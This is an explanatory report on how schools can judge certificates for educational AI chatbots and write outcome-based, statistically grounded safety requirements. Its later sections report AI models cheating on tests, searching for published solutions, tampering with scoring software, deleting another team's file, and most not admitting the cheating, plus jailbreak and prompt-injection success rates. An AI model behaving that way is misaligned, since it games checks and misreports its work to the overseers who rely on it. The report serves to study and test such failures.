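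The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution could have been due to chance. A few very dirty plants in the old system account for some of the gap, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the plants that improved most had been far above it.

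### What an AI scheme could copy

England's proposed scheme would have vendors pay their assessors, as FedRAMP's vendors do. Vendors could still fund the assessments without most of the conflict of interest if each paid a fixed fee to the department, which would then choose an assessor at random from those qualified to examine that kind of product.

Back-checks would be easier for a chatbot than for a factory, since a second assessor could run new test conversations without travelling. The assessor would use an ordinary pupil's account, because vendors could prepare a special version for an announced test. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters only on the day. If the scheme rechecked one certificate in five, an assessor that passed ten products without testing them would have an 89% chance of facing at least one recheck.

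Paying assessors for accuracy would be harder to copy, because two honest assessors may disagree about whether a chatbot answered a sad pupil well, whereas a wastewater sample has one true concentration. A scheme would first have to measure how much careful assessors differ, and then penalise only differences larger than that.

Duflo and colleagues tested all four elements as a package, so copying one alone may not produce the same results. They argue that each part depends on the others. For instance, if plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the back-checks. Some separate evidence supports paying auditors for accuracy, because the pollution they reported under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. That comparison is weaker than the main experiment because the researchers did not assign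 the bonuses at random.

### A privacy seal that pointed to worse websites

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified privacy practices for up to $7,999 a year. Microsoft and eBay had one. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked whether sites with the seal were more trustworthy than sites without it.

Edelman measured trustworthiness independently of the sites themselves, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed each program it found on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Edelman classed a site as untrustworthy if it failed SiteAdvisor's tests, and compared about half a million popular sites. The same sites appear twice in the table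 because Edelman also studied a stricter seal called BBBOnLine.

| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Edelman found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference persisted when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, to check whether certified sites failed more tests because they were more complex.

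Edelman also worked out what a seal needs in order to be informative. It should raise a sensible visitor's confidence only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy),

which means that trustworthy sites hold the seal more often than untrustworthy ones do. For TRUSTe the figures were 0.17% and 0.38%, so a visitor who noticed the seal should have become slightly more suspicious.

The seal seems to have become less reliable as it spread. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. Respectable early members may have given the seal a good reputation, which worse sites then used. But Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behaviour, so the trend is less certain than the main comparison.

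TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and that it tended to err on the side of calling sites untrustworthy. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. The more important limitation is that TRUSTe's rules did not restrict how much email a site could send or ban spyware in downloads. The study therefore shows that the rules left out much of what visitors probably thought the seal covered, not that certified sites were breaking the rules.

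BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau (a business association) and to have a satisfactory record on complaints. Its members did better, but only three of 287 sites failed, so chance could explain the difference. The stricter checks also made the scheme slow. It had issued only 631 certificates at the time of Edelman's study, and it later closed to new applicants.

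In November 2014, the FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, accused TRUSTe of deceiving the public. TRUSTe had promised to recheck every certified company each year, but the complaint alleged that it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. Among other terms, TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and stop misrepresenting its process, in a settlement that became final in March 2015 (FTC, 2015). According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, TRUSTe said the missed checks were less than 10% of the total. Campaigners called the sum "far too low to deter future violations". The FTC replied that it was a significant portion of what TRUSTe had earned from the checks it skipped, according to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC*. The case concerned missed checks and does not confirm Edelman's finding about the sites themselves.

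### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

Some certificates are associated with better outcomes. The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to get organisations to adopt five basic protections, such as firewalls and prompt security updates, against common internet attacks. At the basic level, an organisation completes a self-assessment, and a certification body reviews it. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent tests of the organisation's systems.

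Pye Tait Consulting's government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) cites insurance data showing that, in 2022, certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than organisations with the same policy but no certificate. By November 2024 the figure was 92%, according to Anne W's National Cyber Security Centre post, *A decade of Cyber Essentials*. The 92% figure came from the company that provides the free insurance bundled with the certificate. The post doesn't report how many claims the figure is based on or whether anyone adjusted for differences between the organisations.

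Selection probably explains part of the gap. Fewer than 1% of eligible organisations held a certificate in early 2024, according to The Record, so the holders are an unusual group. They told Pye Tait that they would very likely have adopted the protections without the scheme, and the evaluators suspected that they were already more inclined to be secure. But 35% of holders said they had first obtained a certificate mainly because government contracts required it, which makes the group less self-selected.

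For selection to explain the whole 92% gap in claims, the sorting of careful organisations from careless ones would have to be extreme. Suppose the certificate has no effect, and careful organisations make one claim a year per 100 policies while careless ones make ten (invented figures). If nine in ten certified organisations are careful and nine in ten uncertified ones are careless, the certified group makes 1.9 claims per 100 policies and the uncertified group makes 9.1, a gap of 79%. With that split, the gap could never exceed about 89%, however often the careless organisations claimed, so a 92% gap would need even sharper sorting.

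It is more likely that the protections also prevent some attacks. A 2015 study by Such and colleagues, which Pye Tait cites, found that the five protections dealt with 99% of the internet vulnerabilities it examined, and that none were dealt with without them. This is evidence that the protections work, not that the certificate does, since an organisation can install a firewall without being certified. The government's overview page, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, blurs the two by attributing the 92% to organisations with the "controls in place".

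A school choosing a supplier has little need to know whether certification made a vendor more careful. If careful vendors get certified and careless ones don't, the certificate helps the school pick a careful vendor, even if it changed nothing at either company. The school should be wary of relying on this pattern for long, because once every tender requires the certificate, careless vendors will apply for it too, and only the certifier's checks can keep them out. A government that wants vendors to improve does need to know whether certification makes them more careful.

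### Documents and templates

There is much less evidence about certificates for educational AI. The EDDS Institute told Parliament in May 2026 that certification schemes rely heavily on documents and policy statements from the vendors themselves. It cited a comparison of certification frameworks around the world by Hillman, Holmes and Mavrikis, then under review at a journal. The comparison found strong commitments to ethics, safety and children's rights, but weak arrangements for independent checks and enforcement. These findings describe how the schemes work and don't show whether certified products treat children better or worse than uncertified ones.

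Hillman founded the institute and leads its audits, according to the biographies in *AIED and EdTech Procurement* (Hillman, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), so the comparison is not independent support for the institute's view. But the paper also describes a roundtable where staff from schools, colleges and universities raised similar complaints. They said that nobody effectively made vendors comply with standards on privacy, security and accessibility.

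The institute's own audits avoid one common weakness, because a high mark in one area can't make up for a failure in another. But its sample scorecards show that a label can mislead even when auditors have inspected the product. One vendor got "Strong" for cybersecurity despite little documented evidence of penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in. Another got the same mark although its users logged in with only one check, such as a password. The scorecards list both weaknesses further down, where a busy school might miss them.

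A serious recent allegation of certification without real testing concerns Delve, an American start-up that promised to use AI agents to get companies through security certification in days. Inc. reports that Delve said in January 2026 it had more than 1,000 customers, and that such certificates can decide who wins a tender. In March, an anonymous writer, DeepDelver, accused the company in a piece titled *Delve* of drafting the assessments that independent auditors were supposed to write. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises the charge as fabricated evidence and audit firms that rubber-stamped reports. Delve's chief executive called the allegations "falsified", according to Infinity Compliance.

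The accusers rely on leaked SOC 2 reports, the security reports that American agencies often accept when they can't judge a vendor's answers about AI. Cyber Matters says 493 of 494 were essentially the same document, down to the grammatical errors, and that none of the 259 reports covering a period of operation recorded a security incident. Auditors reuse standard wording, so similar text proves little by itself. The accusers also allege that conclusions were written before customers had described their companies, which would be much harder to defend. The clean records are suspicious, but how suspicious depends on how common reportable incidents are. If each company had a 2% chance of one, the chance of none among 259 would be about 0.5%, while at 1% it would be about 7%.

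### Conditions for an informative certificate

These cases suggest what a school or a scheme owner should look for before relying on a certificate:

- Bad products sometimes fail. Edelman's inequality can't hold if everyone who applies gets the badge. TRUSTe had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to require a change from a member. A scheme should publish how many applicants it refuses and how many certificates it withdraws.
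- The assessor loses nothing by reporting a failure. This has the best support, because audit firms in Gujarat behaved differently at the same time under two payment systems.
- The fee covers the cost of the work. Plants under Gujarat's old system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, though a proper one at a textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped measurements. Delve's customers paid as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for a package of several certificates, according to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*. Automation can lower costs honestly, but a very low price is a reason to ask what the assessor did.
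- Somebody else repeats some of the tests. Auditors in Gujarat who had recently faced a back-check became more accurate even at plants under the old system, although Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.
- The examination covers the harm that worries the buyer. Pye Tait surveyed 53 organisations that held ISO 27001, a certificate for managing information security, but not Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the five basic protections. A school worried about self-harm should therefore want a certificate based on conversations about self-harm.
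- The checks continue after the badge appears. TRUSTe's seals stayed on websites it had not rechecked, and a chatbot can change much faster than a privacy policy.
- A bad result costs the vendor something. This matters if the certificate is supposed to improve products as well as describe them. Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the plants in the year before the experiment, and it kept its harshest penalties for those far above the limit. Those were the plants that reduced their pollution most once the audits became more honest. If schools go on buying a chatbot that has lost its certificate, its vendor has much less reason to fix it.

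## How can a requirement be written so that meeting it makes the product safer?

A school that can't find a certificate it trusts can still improve its own spreadsheet. Almost any vendor today could tick the row "The product has a content filter." A list of ten banned words would satisfy it, because the row names a component but not what the component should achieve.

A product can include a safety control that only partly works. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 AI models on cybersecurity puzzles, with increasingly stern instructions not to cheat. The strictest instruction cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more after a warning. A checklist that recorded only whether a model had been given the instruction would not show these differences.

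### Rewriting the row

The schools buying the homework chatbot should start by naming the harm they want to prevent. Filters have many uses, so the schools pick one event: the chatbot encourages a pupil to self-harm or explains how to do it. (The row about alerts covers a different failure, in which no adult finds out.) The row no longer mentions a filter, so the vendor can prevent the event another way, for instance by keeping the chatbot to approved lessons.

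The requirement then needs a test. Safeguarding staff write conversations in which a pupil brings up self-harm, directly or indirectly, and a tester runs them through an ordinary pupil account. The test should also include harmless conversations, such as a pupil asking about *Romeo and Juliet*, or a vendor could pass by making the chatbot refuse to discuss anything sad. False alarms can also do harm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026) describes how an AI camera system in a Baltimore County school mistook a bag of chips for a gun.

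The pass mark, the tester, the schedule and the remedy complete the row. The figures below are invented.

| Part | What the schools write |
|---|---|
| Harm | The chatbot encourages a pupil to self-harm or explains how to do it |
| Test | 300 conversations about self-harm and 100 harmless ones on nearby subjects, through a pupil account with the school's own settings |
| Pass mark | No harmful reply in the 300, and no more than five refusals in the 100 |
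| Tester | Someone the schools choose, using conversations the vendor has not seen |
| Repeats | Before launch, before any change of model or standing instructions, and every term |
| Remedy | The vendor switches off open-ended chat for pupils within one working day and restores it after passing a fresh test. After 30 days without a pass, the schools may leave with a refund |

The test before launch works as a gate, and the repeats and the remedy go in the contract.

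The remedy is the hardest part to get right, because a vendor that owed £5,000 for every harmful reply that came to light would have a good reason not to look for them. The schools would do better to tie any fine to late reporting or late repair. Switching off one function also protects pupils immediately, and the schools are more likely to do this than cancel a product their teachers use every day.

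### How many conversations are enough?

The figure of 300 comes from a short calculation. If the chatbot gives a harmful reply in a share *p* of such conversations, the chance that *n* independent conversations all go well is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* at 1%, this falls below 5% once *n* reaches 299. If the true failure rate were 1% or higher, a clean run of 299 would happen less than one time in 20, so the schools can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. For a limit of 0.1%, they need 2,995 clean conversations. Dividing three by the number of clean conversations gives the approximate limit, which is 1% for 300 and 0.1% for 3,000. No number of clean conversations can show that the rate is zero.

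A pass mark of zero failures can also reject good products. A chatbot that fails in 0.5% of conversations has half the failure rate the schools allow, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 test conversations without a failure. A longer test that allows a few failures makes good products more likely to pass. Every row in the next table gives the same 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

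| Failures allowed | Conversations needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

A vendor that wants to pass reliably therefore has to aim well below the limit, which is good when the harm is this severe. But the school that allows two failures must still require the vendor to fix both.

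Whether 1% is low enough depends on the size of the buyer. If pupils at one school have 20 conversations a year about self-harm, a 1% rate means an 18% chance of at least one harmful reply that year. Across 1,000 such schools, it means about 200. A national body would have good reason to insist on 0.1%, and could much more easily afford the extra testing.

### When a clean result means little

The calculation assumes that the test conversations are a fair sample of real ones. Suppose 30% of pupils who bring up self-harm do so gradually, after half an hour of ordinary homework, and that the chatbot fails in 5% of those conversations but never when a pupil is blunt. It then fails in 1.5% of all conversations in which pupils bring up self-harm. A tester who writes 300 blunt opening messages will see no failures, while one who tests 300 conversations with the real mixture has a 99% chance of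 seeing at least one.

Safeguarding leads know how pupils talk, so they are better suited than engineers to write these conversations. Their past cases, with identifying details removed, would be a good starting point.

The conversations also have to differ from one another. If a tester writes ten situations and words each one 30 ways, the result is closer to ten tests than to 300, because a chatbot that copes with one wording will probably cope with the other 29.

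Jailbreaking should be tested separately. Someone trying to jailbreak the chatbot will keep changing tactics until something works, so the success rate depends on the attacker's skill and patience and can't be added to the failure rate for ordinary pupils.

A public test soon stops measuring much. A vendor could block the test's exact phrases or train its detector on them, and would then pass even if the chatbot had not improved on anything else. Even an honest vendor may rent a model that has already been exposed to the questions. Kouremetis used a public benchmark, and some models searched the internet for published solutions. On average they passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating.

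The schools can publish a few sample conversations, so that vendors know what to expect, and keep the rest private. Each private conversation passes through the vendor's servers during testing and may stay in the logs, so testers should retire conversations after a few uses and write new ones. They could also run some public and some private conversations on the same day. A vendor that does far better on the public ones has probably prepared for them.

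### What Gray Swan's figures can tell a buyer

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up launched in December 2026, suggests that some AI behaviours can be measured well enough to put a number in a contract. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the software that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was still using.

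| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

A buyer can safely conclude that the models at the two ends of the table behave very differently on these tasks. The developer's name is a poor guide to a model's behavior, since Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. A contract should therefore name the exact model and require a new test if the vendor switches to another.

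The buyer can't rank models with similar scores. Gray Swan averaged the results of 25 scenarios, and testers ran each variant only five times. For Claude Opus 5.5, Faisal gives a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% also has a margin of error, so the order of those two could easily change in a larger test.

A buyer also cannot assume that the figures hold for a different behaviour or setting. Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI reads. The rate can also depend on the agent's surroundings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments in which agents that seldom cheated alone nearly always did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026)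 reports that five leading models all cheated on a set of cybersecurity tasks given by the UK's AI Security Institute, and that most would not admit it. A tester should therefore check what the agent did rather than rely on the agent's own account.

The cheating score matters very little for the homework chatbot, because the chatbot only talks to pupils. It would matter more for an agent that marks coursework or updates attendance records. The tracker's benchmarks for sycophancy and manipulative "dark patterns" come closer to what English schools want to know, but they test a developer's model without the vendor's instructions and filters. A school could use such scores to decide which vendors to question first, but it would still have to test the finished product.

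Resistance to jailbreaking can now be measured too. In a public competition that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, the success rate of attempts to break the models ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for a model from Nvidia. England's standards call for "robust protection" without specifying how much. The Department for Education could at least use results like these to set a maximum success rate for a stated amount of attacker effort.

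Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Huo (2026) reported for NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, that the whole field faces questions about its independence and the state of its science. Gray Swan releases its data for free, broken down by model and environment, so others can check at least some of its work.

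### Safety cases and the Nimrod

Well-written rows in a spreadsheet don't establish whether all the results together make the chatbot safe enough. A safety case is meant to establish this through an argument, based on evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Industries such as aviation, nuclear power and offshore oil have used safety cases for decades.

For the chatbot, the main claim might be that pupils aged 11 to 16 can safely use it for homework without supervision. Three smaller claims would support it:

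- The chatbot very rarely gives a harmful reply about self-harm. The evidence is the test of 300 conversations.
- If a pupil seems to be in distress, a responsible adult finds out in time to help. The evidence is the trial alert late on a Friday, along with the staff rota.
- New models don't undo the first two claims. The evidence is the vendor's record of tests before each change.

A safety case is useful here because someone has to explain in it why these claims are enough. A careful reader might ask what happens in August, when pupils can still log in but the safeguarding lead is on holiday. Every row in the spreadsheet could be complete without anyone having noticed this gap. The vendor could close it by sending summer alerts to a staffed service, or the school could turn the chatbot off until September.

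The best-known warning about safety cases comes from the Royal Air Force. In September 2006 one of its Nimrod aircraft caught fire soon after mid-air refuelling and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod over the previous few years. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that it was riddled with errors and had missed the dangers that brought the aircraft down. BAE had left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for more than 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to document that conclusion.

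This is a serious objection, because a safety case is longer and more persuasive than a checklist and so can hide more. A school that received 200 pages from a vendor would probably read the summary. But Haddon-Cave recommended improving safety cases rather than abandoning them. He wanted shorter documents that the people who operate the equipment could understand and had helped to write. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", to remind their writers to look for danger.

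A buyer can reduce the problem by asking for only a few pages and assigning somebody to try to prove them wrong. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes something similar for companies that develop the most powerful models, several of which have agreed to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Apollo wants those evaluators to verify or falsify the developers' safety claims and publish what they find. It warns that the arrangement "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Apollo carries out evaluations, so it would benefit from demand for them, but its warning also applies to the Nimrod, where a critic would have made no difference unless somebody had been willing to ground the aircraft.

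### What buyers can borrow

Few schools will write all this from scratch, and three recent documents offer some help.

The professional engineering body IEEE (2025) publishes a standard for buying AI, IEEE 3119-2025. It covers defining the problem, preparing the tender, evaluating vendors and their products, negotiating the contract and monitoring it afterwards. Following these steps would help a buyer remember to include a test and a remedy. But because the standard is written for every kind of AI, it can't set a limit on harmful replies for a school. It is also 177 pages long and costs $172, so a small school is more likely to use guidance based on it than the standard itself.

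The EU's standard clauses come much closer to the rewritten row. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) requires the supplier to test the system before delivery against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. If the buyer asks, the supplier must run the test in the buyer's environment, which could catch errors such as a mistyped email address. Throughout the contract, the supplier must correct any breach immediately.

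The clauses have some weaknesses. The supplier decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and carries out its own conformity assessment. A change to the system requires a new assessment only if the supplier did not anticipate it in the first one, so a supplier that had planned to replace its model could argue that no new assessment was required.

The biggest gap in the EU model clauses for AI procurement is the missing numbers. The accuracy clause refers buyers to an annex for the required levels, but the procurement law scholar Sanchez-Graells points out in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the annex is blank. The annex on robustness and security is nearly blank. Buyers skilled enough to set their own levels would have little need for the clauses. Sanchez-Graells expects inexperienced buyers to fill the gap by citing a technical standard, bargaining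 with the vendor or asking bidders what they would like to promise. In each case, the buyer ends up accepting somebody else's rule.

There is also a light version for AI that the law does not class as high-risk. Sanchez-Graells expected most purchases to use it, and warned that it has no default terms on corrective action or audit. Neither version is binding, and a school that began with the light one would have to add the remedy itself.

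The Federation of American Scientists addresses the shortage of skill more directly. It has six proposals for American schools:

- statewide rules for buying AI
- impact assessments for high-risk systems
- a ban or strict limits on predictive policing tools in schools
- continued monitoring of performance, with a plan for incidents
- state programmes that give districts technical help and hold vendors to account
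- training for superintendents and other senior staff

The state programmes look the most useful for outcome testing. Many districts can't evaluate a vendor's claims, and a state office could write the test conversations, fill in the numbers and lend districts someone who understands the results. Sanchez-Graells similarly argues that the blank annexes in Europe need a library of worked-out options, but thinks this would not be enough and wants an independent authority to approve AI purchases.

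### Testing together

Sharing a test saves schools a lot of work. If it takes 15 minutes to write, run and judge one conversation, the 400 conversations in the rewritten row would take 100 hours, which is more than a small school can spare. If 50 schools shared the work, each would contribute two hours. With about 16 hours each, or 775 in total, they could run 3,000 conversations about self-harm plus the 100 harmless ones, and could set the failure-rate limit at 0.1%. Testing separately would take them 5,000 hours in total and show only that the failure rate was probably below 1%.

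AI can lower the cost further by playing the pupil and giving each reply an initial mark. People should still check a good sample of the marks, especially when the same developer made both the AI judge and the chatbot.

The schools have to agree on which version of the product they are testing. A shared result also doesn't cover local settings, so each school still needs to send its own trial alert.

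Joint testing shares a risk with joint buying. The Federation of American Scientists notes that adopting another state's contract saves effort but can lock many governments into the same terms. Similarly, if the people who write a shared test have never heard a slang term for self-harm, 50 schools will miss it instead of one. The group could reserve a tenth of the test conversations for schools to write themselves, using their pupils' current slang.

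### After the purchase

Some state contracts for AI last a decade or more, and by then the version tested to win the contract will no longer be in use. A full test every term is expensive, so the schools could add a small monthly check of 30 conversations. This would probably catch a large rise in failures within a month, but could take several months to catch a small one. If an update raised the failure rate to 10%, the monthly check would have a 96% chance of finding at least one failure. If the rate rose only to 2%, the chance would be 45% in any one month and 97% over six months.

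Reading real conversations at random is inefficient and intrudes on pupils' privacy. If one conversation in 1,000 touches on self-harm, a teacher who read 300 of them would have only a 26% chance of finding one. The school will learn more by giving pupils an easy way to report a bad reply. When staff find out in some other way that a pupil has been struggling, the safeguarding lead can also check how the chatbot responded. That requires records, and the EU clauses oblige the supplier to keep logs for the length of the contract. An optional term also lets buyers see the logs in real time.

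Every failure that turns up this way should become a new test conversation, for this product and for its competitors.

### What it costs

At £60 an hour, the 100-hour test would cost £6,000, or £18,000 a year if the schools repeated it every term. A vendor that charges 40 schools £500 a year earns £20,000, so the tests would take 90% of its income. If the schools paid instead, 2,000 of them could test 20 products every term for £180 a year each. Public funding would also be sensible, because a school that contributes nothing still benefits when a vendor repairs a fault.

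Testing also slows buying. A month's delay does little harm if the school already has a decent product. But many pupils will spend that month using free chatbots that no school has tested, and a careful process that takes a year could leave them worse off than a hasty one. Full testing makes sense for the few checklist rows where the harm is severe and the control is unreliable, but the school can leave the row on single sign-on as it is.

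An outcome test can narrow a vendor's attention, as a list can. A vendor that has to pass 300 conversations about self-harm may neglect eating disorders, just as Holmstrom and Milgrom's teachers might drill only what appears in the exam. The schools could spread the 300 conversations over six kinds of harm and not tell the vendor which six. If all of them went well, the failure rate for that mixture would still probably be below 1%. But with only 50 conversations on each subject, the schools could rule out only failure rates above about 6% for self-harm alone. Covering more kinds of harm would therefore mean knowing less about each, unless a group of schools had enough money for 1,800 conversations and could run 300 on each.
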